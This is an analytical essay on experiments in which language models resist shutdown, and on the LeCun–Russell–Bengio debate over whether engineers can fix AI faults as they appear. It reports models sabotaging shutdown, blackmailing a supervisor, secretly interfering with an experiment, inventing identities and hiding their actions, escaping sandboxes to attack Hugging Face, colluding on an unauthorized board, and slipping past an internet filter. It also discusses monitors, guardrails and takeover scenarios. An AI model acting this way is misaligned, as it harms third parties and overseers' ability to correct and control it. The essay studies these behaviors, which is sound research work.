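Since 2025, researchers have run many tests in which a language model learns that someone is about to switch it off. Some models have sabotaged the shutdown, and others have used blackmail. If a survival instinct caused this behavior, LeCun and Zador were wrong to think that a machine would have one only if someone built it in.

A model might instead resist only because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, as with Russell's coffee robot. Or it might be imitating its training text, which includes decades of science fiction about computers that refuse to be turned off. The three explanations predict different results, although more than one could be true of the same model.

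| Explanation | Resistance should grow when | Resistance should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting want for survival | The shutdown is permanent | Hardly ever, even after the task is finished |
| By-product of the task | A shutdown would ruin more of the work | The task is over, or the instructions rank shutdown above it |
| Imitation of stories | The scene resembles a familiar plot | The scene is ordinary, or the training text told different stories |

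### Math problems with a shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether models would allow a shutdown in the middle of a task. In the design described by Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thirteen models worked through a list of math problems, using the same command to request each one. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a shutdown script. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

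Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered the rate only to 67 percent, while telling it that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered the rate to 2 percent. Resistance depended heavily on the exact conditions, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that it reached 97 percent in some of Palisade's more than 100,000 trials, despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

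Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, traced the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, with no clear statement of which took priority. The two researchers built their own version of the test and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the test, which often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was a trick or that getting past it was the real puzzle.

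| Condition | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Instruction that complying comes before the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown notice arrives only after the task is finished | 100% |

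As Thorstad also notes, the clearer instructions removed all resistance in three of the five models, but not in o3 or its smaller relative o4-mini. Zero resistance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

The last two conditions are the most informative. If the model wanted to survive, the threat of permanent deletion should have made it less compliant, but it did not. Once the task was over, the model accepted shutdown without special instructions about priorities. Both results favor the task explanation, though the model could still have a weak desire to survive that clear orders override. A Palisade researcher later agreed with Nanda that something like a drive to complete tasks explained much of the resistance, and said that Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive.

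The clear instructions that led to perfect scores covered only shutdown, so they are a narrower remedy than they appear. A model that protects itself to finish a task might, for the same reason, hide a mistake or take someone else's computing power. Its developers would have to anticipate those acts too, or find an instruction general enough to cover them.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In a 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic tested whether 16 models working for a company would deliberately harm people there to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known scenario, the model can infer from fictional emails that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and other scenarios involved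 corporate espionage and murder.

In one variant, Anthropic's researchers gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is the best evidence in these tests that models want to survive, because the model had no task to protect and its successor would carry on the company's work. The researchers were less sure, and suspected that the models acted from a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and suspicion of the set-up.

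Some models wrote in their reasoning that their own survival came first. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether such sentences affected the models' decisions. They used four openly available models and collected 20 chains of reasoning from each, all ending in blackmail. They removed a sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times. If the same idea came back later in the text, they removed it again until it no longer reappeared. Then they compared the outcomes with and without that idea.

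Removing the sentences about self-preservation made almost no difference. The effect was about 0.001 to 0.003 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, where zero means identical. For a model that would otherwise choose blackmail half the time, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues concluded that the sentences about self-preservation worked more like after-the-fact justification.

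This weakens the survival explanation but doesn't refute it. Removing a sentence does not remove whatever in the model produced it, so a desire to survive could still affect the decision without appearing in the text. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent of their shutdown analysis.

### The comparison with talking apes

The strongest general criticism of these experiments comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for other chimpanzees. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had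 unknowingly prompted them, and Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has repeated several of the same mistakes. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions and clear theories, and tend to describe models as if they had human beliefs and desires. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models.

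Summerfield and colleagues' best example is a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. The model may waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They argue that many tests of scheming have the same structure with a more menacing story. This criticism fits Palisade's test well. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and the resistance to shutdown disappeared once they removed the conflict between the instructions.

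Summerfield and colleagues point out that the blackmail study put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal. The result therefore shows that models can choose blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so at work. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals nothing about the actor's own desires. That is a good reason not to infer that the model wants to survive, but it is much less reassuring about safety, because a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends real threats.

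Even some researchers who worry about losing control of AI rate this evidence as weak. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about extreme risks from AI. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious flaws, not that self-preservation is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and some of the most striking behavior came a year later.

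### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI itself recorded behavior that arose without a fictional scenario written to provoke it. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills, and had given the agents internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it often did to measure what a model could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs.

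| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it changed its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used material it had left behind.

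According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, which may have pushed it toward more extreme methods. But some agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed for the intended solution. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior", an apt term for granting a wish by means nobody wanted.

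These runs are the clearest evidence for the task explanation. The agents acquired false identities and concealed what they had done, even though nobody had threatened to switch them off. The runs therefore do not test whether the agents want to survive. Imitation may have played some part, because AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. AISI also cautions that it saw only a few events, under conditions that ordinary users don't have.

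### 63,000 requests to stop

The largest shutdown test of 2026 used ordinary programming tasks instead of an invented plot. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut off records of 150 tasks at ten points each, inserted one of six versions of a request to stop, and recorded how each of seven models responded, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

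Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of standard programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 percent of tests in all three settings, while the open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7 percent on one set of tasks.

Biyani and colleagues had also run the two sets of standard tasks without a signature to check. On Terminal-Bench 2, the harder set for most models, Qwen's failure rate was then 47.5 percent, and Fable 5's was 23 percent, up from zero with a signature. Some of this disobedience may have been sensible, because a model that ignores every unverified order to stop is harder to trick, though it is also harder to stop when the order is real. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32,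 and Fable 5 obeyed one.

The reasons models most often gave for carrying on were that they doubted the request, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In the developer sessions, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished the work but not yet submitted it. These stated reasons favor the task explanation, although Macar and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that models report their reasons accurately.

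The wording of the requests provides better evidence. In all three data sets, models disobeyed least when the message said that the requesting team had canceled the task. The task explanation predicts this result, because a canceled task leaves nothing to finish. The low rate might also be explained by the message not mentioning termination of the model. But a plain request to stop now doesn't mention it either, and in the developer sessions models disobeyed that request 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for cancellation. Nearly all of the difference came from Qwen, so it may not hold for other models.

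The low overall rates are reassuring about obedience during programming work. But the tests don't measure whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals stated in the model's instructions. A goal picked up in training might produce stronger resistance.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found behavior that the task explanation does not cover. In a simulation, each model acted as a research agent whose files showed that it had objected to an experiment on AI models and that the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. The other 11 models interfered secretly only once in 220 runs, though most of them sometimes intervened openly.

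Gemini's interference undermined its assigned task, and the scenario did not threaten to shut it down. The model may have been acting on values it learned in training or playing the objector described in its files. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini, so these rates are a poor guide to how models compare or how often this would happen in practice.

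### Learning from stories

In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that the further training it used at the time made the behavior neither worse nor better. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers thought Claude had most likely learned the behavior from science fiction. This could explain why models blackmailed even when they had no task to protect, since the test scenario closely resembled plots in their training data.

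A controlled experiment shows that text can have this kind of effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and the experiment cannot show what caused Claude's blackmail.

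If a model imitates the same character everywhere, the imitation is hard to distinguish from a lasting goal. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers in which an AI treats its own continued operation as worth preserving. In 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, a second model talked with each trained model and a third scored the conversation for self-preservation. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 because the trained model argued clearly for its own survival, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone. Training on text can therefore teach a model to defend its existence in situations it never saw in training.

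*Existential Indifference* describes a test meant to detect whether a model prefers to preserve itself. The model judges whether a new AI should replace an old one, first as the old AI and then as the new one. If it invents costs of switching as the old AI but dismisses the same costs as the new one, the researchers infer a bias toward self-preservation. The test holds the facts constant while changing whether the model benefits from the switch. But the model is still playing an assigned role, so a biased answer could also reflect how it expects that character to respond.

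### What this means for Russell and LeCun

Russell's argument assumes only that an AI is trying to complete its task. An AI agent that sabotages a shutdown to finish its math problems, or deceives strangers to solve a hacking challenge, behaves like his coffee robot, whether or not it also wants to survive.

All of that is consistent with LeCun's own claim, because a model whose resistance ends with the task does not have survival as a goal in itself. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results also support one of his replies to Russell, that the robot has no motive to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. The evidence is mixed on his claim that sub-goals are much weaker than built-in objectives. GPT-5 and o3 almost always stopped resisting after a simple instruction, but Grok 4 usually did not.

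The imitation explanation is a bigger problem for LeCun's argument. If Anthropic is right, Claude learned from stories to act as if it wanted to survive, though nobody chose those stories for that purpose. But developers may be able to train such behavior out. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests.

None of these experiments shows a model trying to take control from humanity. Thorstad points out that Palisade's test involved no significant harm, and that resisting shutdown during a math exercise is weak evidence that an AI would resist while causing a catastrophe. AISI's runs come closer to what worried researchers fear, because the agents tried to harm real people's interests while pursuing an assignment. AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety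 training needed that instruction.

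## Will engineers fix the problems as they appear?

AISI's hacking runs and the shutdown tests show that AI agents sometimes break limits to finish a task. LeCun and Ng expect engineers to correct such faults, as they have in other machines. Someone can hold this view and still accept that AI will be very capable, and may even seek power, as long as they expect people to notice and fix each problem before it does irreparable harm.

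### From brakes to jet engines

LeCun argued early on, in a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off, and no brakes. Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the worry was about incidental harm rather than malevolent machines. He quoted Russell's explanation that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. A car told only to arrive as soon as possible would drive through crowds at top speed, even with excellent brakes, because braking would not serve its objective.

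In 2023 LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (reported by TechSpot). He told TIME that year that people who fear a sudden AI takeover imagine something like a company in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the tests and filling it with a thousand passengers, whereas real airliners took decades of careful engineering.

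He gave the fullest version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. He said that nobody discovered a general principle that makes turbojets safe, and that manufacturers have no separate group for turbojet safety because a better engine is also a safer one. He concluded that making AI safe requires better AI, not special safety provisions. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

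Aviation does have people who work only on safety, though many of them work outside the manufacturers. Regulators must certify an engine before it carries passengers. In one of the required tests, the manufacturer breaks off a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing will contain it. LeCun himself has given regulation some credit, in a talk that Digital Watch summarizes in *Steering the future of AI*.

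He went further in Seoul on October 12, 2026, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In 2023 he had told TIME that AI safety was a complicated problem that engineers hadn't "even begun to solve", because they lacked a good design. According to 박, he added in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. The claim about jets depends on what the standards are and whether companies follow them. The claim about gradual progress matters more to his argument, because engineers can learn from early failures only if those failures are small.

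### Is there anything to work on yet?

In his best-known comparison, Ng said in 2015 that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there may become a real problem one day, but nobody has landed on Mars yet.

Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or drink there. He also argued that if astronomers discovered an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody would know how long a solution would take. The right time to start depends on how long the work takes as well as when the danger arrives, and Ng's comparison is based only on when the danger arrives.

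Ng doesn't oppose safety work on existing AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation about a proposed pause in AI development, he said that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than a pause, and LeCun agreed. Human-level AI also seems closer now than when Ng made his Mars comparison. In the talk that Digital Watch summarizes, LeCun said it might be only 5 to 10 years away, though probably not by way of today's language models.

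LeCun's comparison with turbojets in 1930 is harder to dismiss, since making a machine safe is difficult without knowing how it works. But engineers can study a design before anyone builds it. Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January 1930, seven years before he first ran one. LeCun published a design for an autonomous AI in 2022, and critics have examined how its safeguards would work.

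Narayanan and Kapoor have a more careful reason for not designing defenses against superintelligence now. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and recover from harm without having to predict it. They favor incident reporting, whistleblower protections, stronger cyber defenses, and competition among many AI developers, including those that release their models openly. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems and one failure could spread everywhere.

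They also expect organizations to catch dangerous systems in the ordinary course of adopting them. An organization will not put an AI in charge of important decisions until the AI has handled minor ones well. A system that interprets instructions in absurd and harmful ways should fail long before then.

Resilience can do a lot to block the routes to a catastrophe. Secure computers, for example, are harder to hack, whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI. Granting trust gradually is a weaker defense, because it fails against an AI that behaves well in minor jobs to get important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and place several defenses between the model and anything it might damage. How much protection this gives depends on how well people can interpret those internals, which is an unsolved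 research problem.

### How flying became safe

The accident figures support LeCun's account of aviation. American airlines had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, fewer than 2 ten years later, and about 0.1 by 2014, according to the insurer Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study* (2014), which uses Boeing's figures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that the worldwide risk to passengers fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, halving about every nine years.

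TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind these figures. The International Air Transport Association still counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024. People accept that record because each crash kills, at worst, a few hundred people, but the same failure rate would be alarming in a machine whose worst failure could kill everyone.

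The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how engineers learned from crashes. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its operator grounded the fleet, engineers modified the aircraft to address the causes they thought most likely, and flights resumed on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the cabin tore open from metal fatigue. Aircraft designers everywhere used the findings.

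Four conditions made this possible:

1. The failure was visible. An airliner that breaks up in flight does not go unnoticed.
2. It was survivable for everyone else, so there were people left to investigate and rebuild.
3. It was traceable. Investigators had wreckage, and could reproduce the fault in a tank.
4. It was fixable before the next flight, because airlines could keep the aircraft on the ground.

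The Comet's engineers got the last step wrong in March 1954, when they returned the aircraft to service with the wrong repairs, but they could try again because the other three conditions held.

A simple formula shows why survivability matters so much. Suppose that engineers have to learn from N failures before a technology becomes reliable, and that each failure has a chance d of being final, because it kills everyone or leaves people permanently unable to correct the machine. Then

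P(people get through the learning period) = (1 − d)^N

For airliners d is zero, so N can be any size. If d were 1 in 1,000, people would have a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 failures, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000. LeCun could reply that d is zero for present AI, and he has told TIME that current systems pose no existential risk. If he is right, the remaining question is whether engineers can learn enough while d is still zero, and whether what they learn will still work once it isn't.

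### Repairing faults that people know about

There is good evidence that engineers can repair an AI's known faults. In 2023, Ng cited the step from GPT-3, which had mostly learned to predict text, to models trained to follow instructions. He found the later models much less toxic, though they still made things up. Anthropic has also reported progress on its blackmail tests, and in an August 2026 study, automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research tasks) mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If AI speeds up repair as much as it speeds up everything else, the skeptics' case becomes stronger. But the ten failures were targets from the start, so the study didn't test whether unnoticed faults can be found.

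The longer record is less encouraging. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes AI systems that have surprised their makers for decades by exploiting loopholes in the objectives they were given. Engineers can close a loophole once they have seen it, but they haven't found a way to stop learning systems from finding new ones. A fix for metal fatigue works in every later aircraft, whereas a patch for one loophole may not prevent the next. These loopholes did little damage, though, because the systems that found them were mostly weak and confined to games or simulations.

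Bengio raised this difference in power in his 2019 exchange with LeCun. He wrote that a more capable agent can more easily exploit a flaw in its objective and causes more damage when it does so, which leaves people less warning and less time to react. This can happen even when progress is gradual. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio has since worried about machines acquiring "preservation goals" of their own. Unlike a turbojet, a machine with such a goal would have a reason to hide its faults from the people testing it.

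Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest claim about irreversible failures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) separates the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Beforehand, they argue, engineers can run as many experiments as they want on systems too weak to escape or resist correction. But the methods have to work on a system strong enough to do both, and if they fail there, nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot reach to repair after launch.

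Their argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability, so LeCun's claim about gradual progress doesn't fully answer it. But it does require something like a single threshold. If there are many AI systems of similar strength and people use some to watch the others, one that escapes its owner might do a great deal of harm and still be defeated. Their argument may also understate how much people can learn from experiments before that threshold, because weaker systems already show some of the failures feared in stronger ones.

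LeCun does expect such a balance. He told Fridman that any advance soon meets a countermeasure, and that knowledge spreads so fast that nobody gets far ahead. His example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which others reproduced within three months. Fridman objected that it mattered a great deal who built the first nuclear weapon. Three months was a short lead then, but METR estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can manage now doubles every 89 days, so a developer three months ahead would have agents that can manage tasks about twice as long.

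### The safeguards LeCun listed in 2019

In his Facebook debate with Russell about the coffee robot, LeCun gave several reasons to think people could stop a dangerous machine. One was that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would build a superintelligent machine with open-ended objectives and no safeguards.

Russell answered with the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as routine maintenance, while Russell saw capable people putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. Both were right, since the objective was wrong and people changed it. But Facebook changed it after the system was already in use, and the system could not resist the change.

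Bengio added in the same thread that people "can easily do stupid things", and that greed might lead someone to release a dangerous AI even if good safeguards existed. He later told Fortune (2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition pushes them to build ever more powerful systems. Even sensible designers under that pressure could leave out a safeguard because they think it can wait.

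LeCun next argued that engineers can amend a machine's objectives when they lead to bad behavior. This is true today, since developers can retrain a model whenever they like. But the ability to retrain isn't enough if the fault is hidden, because engineers won't amend an objective that seems to be working. A system that plans ahead may also have a reason to prevent the change, if agents try to keep their goals as the instrumental convergence thesis claims.

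LeCun also argued that machines are physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one, so people could destroy a machine smarter than they are. In 2023 he said that even a very advanced AI would run in a data center "with an off switch", according to Digital Trends. This vulnerability is probably the best reason to think that an early takeover attempt would fail. But somebody has to know that the machine needs switching off, and shutting down one data center wouldn't stop an agent that had copied itself to computers elsewhere. People may also refuse to switch the machine off if hospitals and banks depend on it. The virus example also shows that an attacker can do enormous damage without being intelligent at all, so it offers little reassurance about an attack by an AI.

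The last proposed safeguard is to use one AI against another. In his 2016 post, LeCun argued that since narrow programs beat people at chess, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy a malevolent general one, though he labeled the whole passage as not really serious. In 2019 he made the argument without that label, writing that a machine designed solely to neutralize an evil superintelligence would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. In 2024 he described a milder version to Fridman, in which everyone has an AI assistant that screens out manipulative messages from other AI systems, as a spam filter does now.

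A chess program wins because the rules fix the contest, but a real-world attacker can choose a different one, for example by bribing an employee of the company that runs the defensive machine. A general AI could also build its own specialists. When LeCun suggested that AI systems could set the objectives of other, equally powerful ones, Bengio pointed to experience with existing methods in which one network judges another. The judges tend to be biased, and a network trained hard against a fixed judge doesn't learn what its designers wanted.

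A filter that stops 99 percent of attacks has a 63 percent chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. Adding a second filter that is just as good, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, lowers that chance to 1 percent. If both filters were trained on the same data and miss the same attacks, the second adds almost nothing. LeCun's defense therefore depends less on how clever the defenders are than on how different they are from one another, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor want many developers instead of a few.

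### Guardrails inside the planning machine

LeCun's planned architecture has a more ambitious safeguard. He told TIME that this safeguard would make a machine unable, "by construction", to produce an output that breaks its guardrails. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes the cost module, which produces the score that his planner is meant to keep low. The guardrails would be terms in that score.

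The cost module has two halves. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and covers immediate discomfort such as damage to the machine or, in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, breaking a hard-coded rule of behavior. The other half, called the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on. It is also where the influence of other people and of social norms enters. Put simply,

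cost of a plan = cost of not finishing the task + cost of breaking guardrails

with both added up over the predicted states. If breaking a rule adds 10 to the cost of a plan but saves 12 on the task, the machine will break the rule. Designers can avoid this by making the rule a strict limit, so that the search throws out any plan that breaks it, however much the plan would save.

Independent research supports putting safeguards outside the part of a system that learns. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (February 2026) argues that when safety is only trained into a robot's model, nothing stops a dangerous action if the model fails in an unfamiliar situation. It recommends a separate check between the robot's decision and its movement. On this point, LeCun has a better plan than a company that relies on training alone.

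It is harder to decide what to write in the cost module. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that a machine might feel something like hunger, pain and curiosity, and might find human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes goes through all the paper's passages about the module and argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would give the machine reasons to gain control over its surroundings, for instance so that it could recharge without anyone's permission.

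The kinder drives would need some way to recognize joy. Byrnes imagines a method in which people rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze that network inside the cost module. A machine might then get an excellent score by keeping people strapped to beds on a heroin drip while they thanked it.

His example is extreme, but a small calculation shows why the problem is more than an odd case. Suppose the check on harm misses only one harmful plan in 10,000. If the search considers a million harmful plans, about 100 of them will look safe. The search will rank any of these above the harmless plans if it does the task with fewer resources. A better search considers more plans, so it finds more harmful ones that the check misses.

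Byrnes admits that he is guessing how LeCun would build the module. In the paper, the module's input is the machine's own description of the world instead of raw video. This changes the details of Byrnes's example and adds a difficulty, because a fixed module would have to interpret a description that keeps changing as the machine learns.

The 2022 paper is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument that objectives can be amended. It requires the hard-wired intrinsic cost to be "immutable", closed even to external modification, so that the machine's behavior doesn't drift. Engineers could still adjust the critic, or switch the machine off and build another with a different module. But if the mistake is in the intrinsic cost, they would have to replace the machine rather than make the quick correction he promised in 2019, and that would work only if the machine didn't resist.

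LeCun told TIME that designing the guardrails isn't as difficult as people make it out to be, because it resembles designing laws. Laws work fairly well on people, partly because judges can consider a law's purpose, and because most people share the values behind it and don't constantly look for loopholes.

Bengio, on the other side of the dispute, is working on something similar. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. As a guardrail, it would examine each output of another AI before that output could affect the world. A clever system may find a convoluted reading of the rules that permits its action, so the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action violates *at least one* plausible reading. This test would also stop some harmless actions. In an interview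 with Wiblin, Bengio said that predictors without goals could soon improve the monitors companies already place around agents they don't trust. He and LeCun both want a separate check on what a machine does, but they disagree about how much research it will take before anyone can rely on one.

### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tests several of these claims. Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

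In an investigation published on August 26, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive was probably to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

LeCun blames the badly designed sandboxes. He told Forlini that incidents like this one are "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same criticism that week, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* observes that LeCun and Bessent agree on the cause but draw opposite conclusions. LeCun sees no reason for fear, while Bessent thinks the companies must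 answer for what happened.

LeCun's account of the cause is persuasive, since a better sandbox would probably have contained the agents. But his optimism rests on a prediction about people, and the incident counts against that prediction. In 2023 he was confident that humans are "not stupid enough" to give vast power to systems that they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Fortune, 2023). Three years later, a leading company built the sandboxes so poorly, by his own account, that the testing itself caused the harm. He could fairly reply that OpenAI had not given the agents vast power, and that a test is the right place to discover a fault.

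Worried researchers can also point out that the agents cooperated on a large scale in a way nobody had planned for, and that their developer didn't connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. A preventable failure is reassuring only if people go on to prevent it. The table compares the incident with the Comet and with the kind of failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

| Condition for learning | Comet crashes, 1954 | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | AI able to resist correction |
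|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | At once | After days; the victim disclosed it before OpenAI knew the source | Perhaps only once it is too late |
| Survivable | By everyone not on board | Yes | Possibly not |
| Traceable | Yes, on the second attempt | Largely, from the agents' messages and reasoning | Uncertain if the system hides its reasons |
| Fixable before the next use | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Only partly, since another agent got past its restrictions in September | There may be no next use |

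OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* and to Axios. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press links the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

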